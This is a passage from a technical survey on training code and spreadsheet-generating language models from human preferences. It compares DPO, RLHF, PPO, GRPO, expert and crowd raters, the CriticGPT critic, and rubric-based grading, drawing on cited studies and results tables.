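The training signal from large pairs also fades quickly. Suppose each workbook has 2,000 tokens that the other lacks, and training makes each of these tokens about 1% more likely in the winner and about 1% less likely in the loser. With $\beta = 0.1$, the winner's lead grows to $0.1 \times (20 + 20) = 4$, and $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.018. The pair then has little further effect, even though the model is almost as likely as before to write any particular broken formula. For the one-token pair to reach the same lead, the probability ratio of `C1` to `0.2` would have to grow by a factor of $e^{40}$, or more than $10^{17}$.

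Reward models have a similar problem because they also learn from one label per pair. Some reinforcement learning methods that use automatic checks have it too. *Ockhamareto* (2026) notes that group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same task, normally gives every token in an output the same credit. For generated test suites, the paper's method instead credits each test separately for the faults it is the first to catch. A developer could similarly assign credit within a workbook by checking cells individually, but a single vote contains no detail about individual cells.

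### Training on judgements of code quality

In *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) trained a model on judgements of code quality and then measured whether its code worked. They collected 10,000 programming requests and four answers to each, drawn from 14 language models. GPT-3.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on one of five qualities, such as readability or efficiency. The researchers set aside 500 requests for testing. For each of the other 9,500, they paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one to train the model with DPO.

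They also used about 100,000 requests with answers from GPT-4 for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good examples without showing it bad ones. The table compares four versions of CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. The second column shows how many problems each version solved on the first attempt in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The other columns show average quality ratings out of ten from two judges, which both compared the answers with GPT-4's.

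| Training | Problems solved | Rating by GPT-3.5 | Rating by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| Supervised | 51.2% | 5.83 | 5.84 |
| DPO | 42.3% | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 43.1% | 7.08 | 5.85 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 13.3 points, and DPO then removed 8.1 of them. Weyssow and colleagues suggest this is because the DPO labels concerned quality, not whether the code worked. GPT-3.5 was also poor at judging correctness. When the researchers asked it to rate solutions for correctness and usefulness, it gave similar ratings to those that passed their tests and those that failed.

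The ratings suggest that DPO partly trained the model to match one judge's preferences. GPT-3.5, which had supplied the labels, rated the model 1.25 points higher when DPO followed supervised training, while GPT-4's ratings barely changed. DPO did improve correctness. With ten attempts per problem, the model trained only with DPO solved 80.5%, compared with 60.4% before training and 82.9% after supervised training. The comparison between DPO and supervised training is uneven because the supervised stage had about ten times as many examples.

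### When a tool can decide which program is better

Yin and colleagues avoided the problem of a weak judge by using tests and software tools to choose the winner of each pair. Despite their paper's title, no people labelled the pairs. They divided six qualities of code into two groups. A check can confirm that a program is correct, secure and free of "code smells" (patterns that suggest poor design), but not that it is as efficient, simple and brief as possible, because a better program may exist that nobody has found. They predicted that supervised fine-tuning would be enough for the first group, and that adding DPO would help with the second by leading the model to better solutions than the fine-tuning examples.

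The researchers trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on solutions to problems from APPS, a large collection of programming exercises. To train for efficiency, for example, they paired the solution that used the fewest processor instructions with the one that used the most. They then gave each model five attempts at each of 500 new problems. A model succeeded on a problem if at least one attempt passed all the problem's tests and met the standard for the quality being measured. Security had its own test. The table shows how many of the six models did better with each method.

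| Quality | A check can confirm the best answer | Supervised better | Supervised, then DPO better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Security | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Freedom from code smells | Yes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficiency | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Simplicity | No | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Brevity | No | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The results supported the first prediction fairly well. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, solved 20.8% of problems before training, 27.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 25.4% after DPO and 25.8% after both. The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. Adding DPO raised the same model's efficiency score by 0.4 percentage points, or two problems out of 500.

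Among programs that passed their tests, adding DPO raised the share of concise ones for all six models. It also improved the simplicity of passing programs for some models, but models given only supervised training usually solved more problems with code that was both simple and correct. Yin and colleagues suggest that DPO may have reduced the number of passing programs.

### DPO and reinforcement learning on code

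In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether DPO could replace reinforcement learning. DPO did well on academic tests, while the best-known chatbots used proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on dialogue and code, and PPO did better in every experiment.

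They also explained why DPO and RLHF can differ although they share an optimum in theory. The two are equivalent only if the preference pairs cover everything the model might write. Suppose a model writes outputs 1 and 2 equally often and never writes output 3, and the only pair prefers 1 to 2. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever output 2 has zero probability, even if the model now writes output 3 in 90% of cases. RLHF's penalty would keep output 3 at zero.

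On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, a 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of problems with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts. AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%. The PPO result was strong at the time, but the two systems differed in much more than their training algorithm, so the comparison doesn't measure the advantage of PPO over DPO.

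Later work suggests that the choice of pairs matters at least as much as the choice of algorithm. In *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in several ways. For DPO, they paired correct programs with incorrect ones, or faster correct programs with slower correct ones. They also used GRPO and a related method, RLOO, both of which rewarded new programs for passing tests and running fast. The table shows the share of problems each version solved on the first attempt on two benchmarks.

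| Training | EvalPerf | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 77.2% |
| Supervised, on the fastest correct programs | 79.2% | 83.2% |
| DPO, correctness pairs only | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| DPO, half correctness and half speed pairs | 81.9% | 85.5% |
| DPO, speed pairs only | 74.7% | 77.3% |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 87.5% |
| RLOO | 82.5% | 89.9% |

After training on speed pairs alone, the model scored slightly lower on EvalPerf than before, even though both programs in every pair were correct. One possible reason is that every rejected program worked, so DPO pushed the model away from working code. With correctness pairs alone, DPO scored best on EvalPerf, while RLOO scored best on Mercury, which has harder problems. EvalPerf has only 109 problems and Mercury 256, so differences of a point or two mean little.

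DPO also beat supervised fine-tuning in Feng and colleagues' study, contrary to Yin and colleagues' result. The source of the examples may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues drew theirs from the model's own attempts, so the model had little new to learn by imitating them, whereas Yin and colleagues included solutions by people and larger models.

In the end, Feng and colleagues used DPO to improve correctness and then RLOO to improve speed. This combination solved 84.3% of the problems on EvalPerf and 90.8% on Mercury. Other developers skip DPO when they can run code during training. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses GRPO because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and can't incorporate new results during training. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes an advantage of DPO, which is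 that its pairs can come from any source, including other models.

### A model that kept dropping rows

The informal report *When SFT and DPO could not teach “don’t drop the row”* (2026), by Iris Shen, describes training a model to clean up messy tables, for example by making the units consistent, while keeping all the real data. The model learned to tell good outputs from bad ones but didn't produce better outputs itself. The report covers only one small personal project with five training runs.

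Four supervised runs taught the model to write valid files with consistent units, but it still left out rows. On a harder test with tables of 15 to 25 rows, it scored between 0.20 and 0.25 for preserving data, where 1 means it kept everything. Shen had set 0.85 as the minimum for using the model.

Shen then ran DPO on 80 pairs in which the preferred output kept all the rows and the rejected one was missing a random selection of them. Within 30 steps the loss fell to 0.001, and the model ranked every training pair correctly. But its score on the harder test was 0.20, no better than before.

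Shen concludes that DPO only teaches a model to distinguish finished outputs, whereas dropping a row is a decision made during writing. That is too general, because DPO changes the same token probabilities that the model uses when it writes. The run suggests two narrower explanations. The winner's average lead reached 7.7, which corresponds to a weight $q$ of about 0.0005, so the pairs soon contributed almost nothing to training. The losers may also have shown the wrong mistake, because their rows were missing at random, while Shen describes the model as tending to stop early in long tables. Shen could have tested this with pairs built from the model's own incomplete tables, or with reinforcement learning that rewarded keeping every row, but tried neither.

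## Do votes improve when raters can run the output, are specialists or have help?

RLHF and DPO can teach a language model to avoid a fault only if that fault affects raters' choices. Some developers therefore try to make faults easier to notice by letting raters run the output, hiring specialists, or giving raters a model that points out errors. Each may produce better labels, but better labels don't guarantee a better trained model, and few studies have measured both.

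### Voting after both programs have run

*BigCodeArena* (October 2025) describes a public website where people compare two programs by using them. A visitor asks for something such as a web page, a game or a diagram, and two unnamed models each write a program. The site installs the libraries each program needs and runs the programs in isolated environments. It shows nothing until both programs have finished, so a slow model isn't at a disadvantage. Visitors can then click and type in the programs side by side, edit the code and rerun it. They vote for one program, call a tie or say both are bad.

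One visitor asked for an event planner and entered a test event in its form. The visitor then called the page boring, asked for emojis and brighter colours, and checked that a new event appeared in the list. People who can run a program may therefore judge both how it works and how it looks.

Over five months, the site recorded about 14,000 conversations with ten models. The researchers kept 4,731 votes after excluding conversations with fewer than two turns or in which no code ran. To check the votes, two programmers with more than five years' experience ran the code from 470 of these comparisons and cast their own votes. One agreed with the visitors' votes 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, while the two programmers agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. A visitor's vote thus predicted an expert's choice about as well as another expert's vote did.

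Finance experts and SpreadsheetArena's voters agreed on only 56.4% of pairs, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for code because it leaves out ties and the outputs were different. More than half of the requests to the code site were for web pages or games, whose faults often show on the screen. The finance experts also checked formulas that voters may never have opened, whereas the two programmers judged the code in much the same way as the site's visitors had. The programmers had ten minutes per comparison, so they and the visitors could both miss a fault that doesn't appear in ten minutes of use, such as a security hole, and still agree.

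This agreement doesn't show that running the code improved the votes, because the study didn't have a second group judge the same programs from the code alone and compare both groups' choices with test results. The closest evidence comes from model rankings. The site's ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with LMArena's coding ranking, where voters saw only the text of each answer, and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which runs Python programs against tests. If running code made voters much better judges of correctness, one might expect the correlation with BigCodeBench to be higher. But with at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, and the site covers many tasks that BigCodeBench doesn't.

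Most visitors also did little testing. They used the program's interface for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the sessions analysed, and only 5.5% of sessions lasted more than two minutes. Thirty seconds is enough time to notice a button that doesn't work, but not to try many unusual inputs.

Workbooks need more deliberate testing. Opening a workbook is equivalent to running it, but Versions P and Q from the pricing example both show a profit of $2,500 when opened. The rater has to change the price to see the difference. A website for comparing workbooks could change an input like this automatically and show voters both versions before and after the change.

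### Do execution results help model judges?

The same researchers had 15 language models predict the votes in their BigCodeReward benchmark. Each model read the request and both programs, then chose a winner or a tie, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. When the models also received the programs' printed output, error messages and screenshots, 13 of the 15 predicted more votes correctly. The table shows the accuracy of four models without and with this information.

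| Judge | All requests | Diagrams | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% → 62.3% | 55.0% → 71.8% | 52.0% → 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% → 63.8% | 55.7% → 69.8% | 43.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% → 66.2% | 56.4% → 76.5% | 52.2% → 63.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% → 46.8% | 49.7% → 39.2% | 50.7% → 54.5% |

InternVL3-78B became less accurate overall, but it improved on problem solving, where the results are probably mostly text. A smaller version of the model showed the same pattern. Both may have had trouble interpreting screenshots.

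BigCodeReward measures agreement with voters, not correctness, and the voters had seen the programs run. A screenshot gives the judge some of the information the voters had, so it would help the judge predict even a mistaken vote. The researchers also gave different instructions to judges that saw no results, telling them to focus purely on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness, which may have mattered less to voters than how the page looked.

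The researchers used the votes to build benchmarks and didn't train a model on them, so this work doesn't show whether such training leads to better code. Visitors received free access to the models instead of pay, but the researchers had to run every program and lost two-thirds of the conversations to filtering.

### Software engineers as raters

Specialists might notice faults that the public misses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 labelled pairs of answers released by the chip company Nvidia, of which 8,857 concern code. The labelling company Scale AI recruited people with work experience in software engineering to judge the code. Three to five people rated each pair on a six-step scale, from the first answer being much better to the second, and briefly explained their choice. They could search the web but not use language models. The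 published guidelines don't ask them to run the code.

The researchers measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}.$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater chose $i$ and another chose $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. Squaring the difference between $i$ and $j$ makes a reversal count much more than a small disagreement. For code, the result was 0.897, close to perfect agreement.

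However, Wang and colleagues calculated this figure after removing much of the disagreement. For each pair, they kept only the three closest ratings, and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Suppose five engineers give ratings of −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The procedure deletes the last two ratings and records that the first answer is better, even though those two engineers may have found a bug in it. The figure also doesn't show that engineers agree more than other people, because the general-interest pairs, whose raters did not need specialist experience, had a kappa of 0.896.

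The engineers considered clarity, formatting and level of detail as well as correctness. About 55% of their explanations contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate" or "wrong", while 54% contained one linked to clarity or formatting, and 38% mentioned length or detail.

Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on different parts of the data. The table shows each model's accuracy on code in RM-Bench and in JudgeBench, another benchmark whose coding pairs have a known correct answer. The last two columns cover all four subjects in RM-Bench.

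| Training pairs | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, code | Style favours correct answer | Style favours wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (8,857) | 65.5% | 54.8% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Science and mathematics (4,918) | 68.5% | 66.7% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General (18,638) | 63.1% | 59.5% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| All three | 69.3% | 66.7% | 92.1% | 71.1% |

The reward model trained on the engineers' labels was no better at judging code than one trained on about half as many science and mathematics pairs. It may have been worse, but the difference on JudgeBench was only five of 42 coding pairs. The models differed more clearly in how much style affected them. The code-trained model's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points when style favoured the wrong answer instead of the correct one, compared with about 20 points for the science-trained model.

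Wang and colleagues think the guidelines may be responsible. They told the engineers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, while both benchmarks count only correctness. Programmers do have conventions for comments and style, so the engineers were right to consider them. But the reward model has to combine everything in a single score, and it seems to have learned more about style than about whether code works. Hiring specialists may therefore do little to improve votes on functional requirements unless the instructions prioritize checking them.

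The researchers then used RLOO, the reinforcement learning method from the previous section, to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model against the reward model built from all three sets. Its coding score on WildBench, a set of real users' requests, rose from 51.7 to 62.0. Training against an earlier Nvidia reward model raised it to only 57.6. The new labels probably helped, but the comparison can't separate the engineers' contribution from that of the other 23,556 pairs. A language model graded the answers, so the scores don't show how many of the programs worked.

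The researchers also don't say what they paid. If each rating took as long as in CodePrefBench, the code labels would have taken at least 3,450 hours.

### Professionals with more than an hour per comparison

For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work across 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hired experienced professionals to write tasks based on their own jobs and produce a finished piece of work for each. The professionals had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professionals' work with that of language models, without labels showing which was which. The work included spreadsheets, slides and reports, and the experts could consult the source files.

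The researchers scored each verdict $H$ as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. They defined agreement between two experts as

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - |H_1 - H_2|\big].$$

The result was 71%. Experts voting at random would score 50% if they never called a tie, and about 56% if they chose all three verdicts equally often. So even experienced professionals who take their time often disagree about which piece of work is better, as the finance experts did about workbooks.

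The experts' explanations show that presentation still mattered to them. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. It stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly but lost mainly because of formatting errors. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

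Patwardhan and colleagues then told GPT-5 to turn its files into images, inspect them and check its work for errors. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points. Much of that gain probably came from better formatting, though the same instructions also asked for correct results. The experts could reasonably give weight to formatting, since a client may reject an unreadable report even if its figures are right.

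A preference label also records every loss the same way, though losses can mean very different things. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. In another 23%, they thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's. Most of the rest were usable but weaker.

In these comparisons, an expert's first judgment on a given task took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at median wages. At that price, one judgment on each of 50,000 pairs would cost $4.3 million. That is about 14 times the minimum-wage estimate for three judgments on each of 50,000 pairs of short programs.

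Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model as the judge on GDPval tasks, and it agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. If it is near the middle of that range, a cheap model may agree with an expert about as often as a second expert would. It could then replace a second expert's opinion, but it would not be a way to find errors that experts miss.

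GDPval is a test, and the researchers don't report using the experts' choices to train a model to do the work. They also didn't ask non-specialists to judge the same files, so the study doesn't show how much the experts' experience improved their choices.

### Paying bankers to build the models

Developers can also pay specialists to produce work instead of judging it. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reported that more than 100 former investment bankers were helping to train OpenAI's systems to build financial models. According to documents seen by Bloomberg, they earned $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. Finance Magnates' *Financial Services Executive?* adds that each contractor had to deliver one complete model a week that followed professional Excel standards.

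A finished workbook contains much more information than a vote. It shows which cells should hold formulas, how the sheets should link and which conventions to follow. A developer can use it for supervised fine-tuning, as a reference for automatic checks, or as the preferred example in a preference pair. When it is used in a pair, though, the model may learn to recognise a banker's style instead of sound calculations.

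Specialists are expensive. At $150 an hour, a comparison as long as those in GDPval would cost about $270, and building a workbook would usually take much longer than judging one. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published results showing whether the bankers' work improved its models.

### A model that points out bugs

OpenAI tried to help its raters by training a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and wrote down what was wrong. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train the critic by RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had found it. Raters also agreed more about critiques when they had a description of a known bug.

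McAleese and colleagues measured unaided performance by having contractors write their own reviews. The contractors came from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' Python experience. They could run the code and took about 50 minutes per review, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Running a program reveals a bug only if the rater tries an input that triggers it. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their unfamiliarity with some software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

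CriticGPT had an advantage because it was trained on similar inserted bugs, but ChatGPT without this training also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did. On code with natural errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless", although most of those tasks did not involve code.

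In the assisted condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, edit or delete them. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided contractors. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments rather than finding bugs it had missed.

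Developers can decide how many false alarms to accept. CriticGPT generated many possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages that the critique flags and $\lambda$ is a setting. A higher $\lambda$ produces longer critiques that catch more real bugs but also invent more.

McAleese and colleagues measured the quality of the reviews but did not train a new version of ChatGPT on labels from assisted raters. Their experiment therefore shows that assistance helps raters find faults, but not that it leads to a better model. Much of the work also remains, since a person still has to read the code and check each comment.

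Later projects have differed on whether annotators may use a model's help. Nvidia banned it, while Skywork-Reward-V2 required annotators to have a model check code. Critic models have also improved greatly since 2024, and the small models that Farrag tested made few mistakes.

False alarms can still become a problem as the programs improve. Suppose a critic accepts 1.0% of faulty programs and rejects 3.7% of correct ones, as Farrag's models did. If 20% of programs are faulty, 87% of the programs it flags are faulty. If only 2% are faulty, that share drops to 35%, because there are more correct programs to flag by mistake. A rater who always trusted the critic would then reject nearly two correct programs for every faulty one. The rater could resolve many of these alarms by running the program on the failing input that the critic proposes.

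## Does it help to ask raters for more than a choice between two outputs?

When raters record only which of two outputs is better, they leave out useful details, such as a broken formula they found. Researchers have therefore asked raters to judge several qualities separately, point out or correct faults, or grade an output against a list of criteria. Others infer preferences from what people do with generated code. All of these methods can provide more information than a choice between two outputs, but only if people examine the output and training uses the extra information.

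### A separate label for each quality

Xi, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis*, collected separate ratings of the content, coherence and design of slide decks. Three professionals judged each of 2,000 pairs of decks, with both decks in a pair based on the same document. For each quality, they chose one of five levels, ranging from one deck being significantly better to the other being significantly better. They also had to explain each choice in one to three sentences and could add up to three tags, such as one for poor logical flow. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.78, though they had trained together on sample pairs.

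The researchers trained a model to score each quality and to predict the raters' reasons. Its overall scores correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of new slide decks. They don't report a version trained without the reasons, so it isn't clear whether collecting the reasons helped. They used the model to evaluate decks, not to train the system that makes them.

The pricing workbooks show what separate labels could add. Suppose raters compare P, which has the working formula, with Q, which has the colours and notes. Asked which one calculates profit more reliably, 90% choose P. Asked which is better presented, 95% choose Q. Under the Bradley-Terry model, P leads by $\log(90/10) \approx 2.20$ on function, and Q leads by $\log(95/5) \approx 2.94$ on presentation. A developer can combine the two scores as

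$$r(x,y) = w\,r_{\text{function}}(x,y) + (1-w)\,r_{\text{presentation}}(x,y),$$

where $w$ is a weight between 0 and 1. P gets the higher total if $w$ is above 0.57.

The benefit is larger when the language model can write workbooks that are both functional and polished. Suppose, as before, that it starts by writing all four combinations equally often, and that each score depends only on its own quality. With $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, ideal RLHF training makes working formulas $9^5$, or about 59,000, times as common as typed figures. Nearly every workbook would then have both qualities. Training on votes that reflect only presentation would leave a typed profit figure in half of the workbooks.

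Someone still has to choose $w$, because the size of a lead reflects how many raters agree, not how much the quality matters. Raters who never click on the profit cell may guess which workbook calculates better, perhaps from its appearance. But the question might prompt them to look, much as a warning about clerical errors did in Bishop and McDaid's experiments.

DPO can't easily use two opposite labels for the same pair. If $d$ is P's DPO score minus Q's, equally weighted labels give the loss

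$$-\log\sigma(d) - \log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest at $d = 0$. DPO starts there, so the labels cancel and the pair has no effect. A correction avoids this conflict. If someone puts P's formula into Q, the corrected workbook is better than Q on function and equal to it on presentation.

### Comments, sketches and corrections

Apple researchers compared rankings with three other kinds of feedback in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025). They had Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, write web pages, and recruited 21 professional designers to judge them. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four tasks:

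- ranking two pages
- writing comments about one page
- sketching boxes or points on a page and attaching a comment to each
- revising a page in design software

Wu and colleagues turned all of this feedback into preference pairs. For comments and sketches, a language model changed the page's code as the designer suggested, and the researchers labelled the changed page as better than the original. For sketches, the model also received the code that each box covered. For revisions, the researchers labelled the designer's own version as the better one.

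To check the pairs, six members of the research team chose the better page in each without knowing which the designer's feedback favoured. The researchers then trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to select training pairs for a separate version of Qwen2.5-Coder. The same six people compared pages from these versions, the original model and a version trained without designer feedback.

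| Feedback | Examples collected | Agreement with the research team | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six models |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% | Little or no improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six models |
| Revisions | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Designers spent the same time on each task, about 3.7 hours in total, so this is a fair comparison of ways to use an expert's time. Ranking produced almost six times as many examples as sketching, but the model trained on rankings was worse than the one trained on sketches.

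The agreement rates are harder to compare. For rankings, designers chose between two pages that had both passed an automatic quality filter, so the differences were often small. A revision pair contains a page and an attempt to improve it, which should make the better page more obvious. Some of the higher agreement may come from easier pairs. That isn't a flaw if training on those pairs also improves the model more, as the results for sketches and revisions suggest.

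Sketches may have worked better than comments because they were more specific. Designers often used sketches for requests such as making text larger, while general comments included complaints about a page's "information hierarchy", which a language model may not be able to fix. Designers also made more remarks per page when sketching (2.7) than when commenting (1.9).

The reward model trained on sketches also improved two other Qwen models. People preferred pages from one of them, Qwen3-Coder, to pages from GPT-5. However, all the judges belonged to the research team. Each model in the main comparison appeared in only about 135 contests, so a win rate near 50% could be off by about eight percentage points. The judges saw only screenshots, so the study shows that specific feedback can improve a page's appearance, but not that it makes buttons or forms work.

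The same method could suit workbooks. A rater could click on Q's profit cell and write that it should contain a formula, and software could then check whether the repaired cell changes when the price changes. The resulting pair would show exactly what was wrong, but the two files would be nearly identical, and DPO can make the preferred output less likely when the two outputs are similar. Wu and colleagues used such pairs only to fit the reward model, which then chose between pages that the language model had generated separately.

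### Grading against a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of separately scored criteria for one task. Several of the researchers behind SpreadsheetArena later used rubrics to test models on finance workbooks. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes 131 tasks. In 92 of them, a model builds or modifies a workbook, which is graded on an average of 35 yes-or-no criteria (3,225 across the 92 tasks). The other 39 are questions about a workbook with known answers.

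The table shows the six categories of criteria. The last column gives the range of pass rates for five leading models on 75 modification tasks. In the last category, a pass means the workbook avoided the fault.

| Category | Criteria | Example | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula correctness | 1,082 | Years after the first are calculated by adding one | 49–68% |
| Output validation | 765 | Revenue in 2031 is within 2% of $10,342 million | 20–48% |
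| Perturbation | 468 | Changing an owner's share of the investment gives the right new return | 15–37% |
| Model integration | 383 | The discount rate links to the sheet that calculates it | 49–61% |
| Presentation | 334 | Typed assumptions are in blue | 38–67% |
| Pitfalls | 193 | No cell shows an error such as #REF! | 21–49% |

Models did much worse when the judge changed an input than when it only read their formulas.

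The overall score is the share of available points that a workbook earns:

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k p_k\,v_k(y)}{\sum_k p_k}.$$

$p_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $v_k(y)$ is 1 if output $y$ meets it and 0 otherwise. Pitfalls subtract points. A rubric for the pricing workbooks might give three points for the right profit at $50, five for the right profit after the price falls to $45, and two for blue inputs. P scores 80% and Q scores 50%. If the rubric also gives two points for a shaded heading and two for notes beside the assumptions, which only Q has, P's score falls to 57% and Q's rises to 64%. Q then wins even though its profit figure doesn't update when the price changes.

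Kundurthy and colleagues had a similar problem with their early rubrics, which sometimes gave too much weight to superficial signs that a task was complete. The criteria for a workbook's structure also gave too much credit to models that copied a particular template, and penalised valid alternatives. The researchers removed the separate section on structure and put more emphasis on correct results and on what happens when inputs change.

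Raters seem to agree more easily when the criteria are specific. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.826 in a study of 384 criteria, compared with 0.27 to 0.51 when finance experts scored the arena's workbooks from 1 to 5. The workbooks and raters were different, but it makes sense that people agree more about whether a cell changes than about whether a workbook deserves a 3 or a 4. High agreement doesn't show that the rubric contains the right criteria.

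Some evidence suggests that it does. Two former finance professionals reviewed models' workbooks from the benchmark's public tasks and judged whether each would substantially help them or need major rework. They found 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's workbooks helpful, 69% of GPT-5.5's, 56% each for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of Grok 4.20's. Ranking the models by their rubric scores on the eight public workbook tasks gives the same order, except that Sonnet and Gemini no longer tie. This test is small and compares models rather than individual workbooks.

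### The cost of writing and using rubrics

Each BLUEFIN task took about five hours of labour, including review and corrections as standards changed, even though a language model drafted the criteria. GDPval's experts took about as long to make three comparisons, but people can reuse a rubric for any number of outputs. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026) took about ten hours per task, or 1,200 hours for 20 sets of six financial tasks, including preparation of the case files. Two experts worked on the rubric for each set.

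One way to save time is to reuse criteria across tasks. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) has a single expert-written rubric for all its finance workbooks. Some criteria apply to every task, and each task's author marks which of 36 others apply, so the total ranges from 105 to 126. The benchmark also sets its own standards where public codes of practice differ, such as on whether expenses are positive or negative. This prevents a model from losing marks for following one accepted convention when the grader expects another.

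Language models can also write the rubrics. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), three analysts compared automatic rubrics with expert-written ones for 45 financial research questions, without being told which was which. All three preferred the automatic rubrics overall, and a majority preferred the expert-written rubric on only five questions. But the analysts worked for the organisation that ran the study, and the two kinds of rubric used visibly different point systems. The analysts' preference also doesn't show that the automatic rubrics lead to more accurate grading.

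Applying a rubric also costs money. BLUEFIN's judge, GPT-5.4, opens each workbook, changes inputs, recalculates and gives evidence for every decision. This cost about $10 per answer across all the tasks. At that price, grading 100,000 outputs during reinforcement learning would cost about $1 million. Kundurthy and colleagues used their rubrics only to evaluate models.

### Learning rubrics from votes

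Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, trained models on rubric scores to write better research reports, a task that usually has no single right answer. From a group of sixteen experts, three chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. The researchers then trained a language model to write a weighted list of criteria for judging reports on a given request.

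Another model scored both reports on every criterion. The rubric writer received a reward of +1 if the experts' preferred report got the higher weighted score and −1 if it didn't. It also received a reward for criteria that a judge model rated as relevant and comprehensive, and a penalty for an invalid format. It learned to write rubrics that predicted the experts' choices.

Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics as the reward for training a research agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch. The table shows how well different rubrics predicted experts' choices on new pairs, and how the agent scored on a benchmark of 100 research questions after training with each.

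| Source of the rubrics | Experts' choices predicted | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 41.8 |
| People, one general rubric | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| A model that imitated GPT-5's rubrics | About 60% | 43.4 |
| A model trained on experts' choices | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The gain from learned rubrics is large, but language models graded both the training reports and the benchmark, so some of it may reflect what such judges tend to score highly. The researchers also didn't train the agent against an ordinary reward model fitted to the same votes, so the experiment doesn't show that turning votes into criteria works better. Grading also took more hardware than training, with the agents using 32 graphics processors and the judge another 192.

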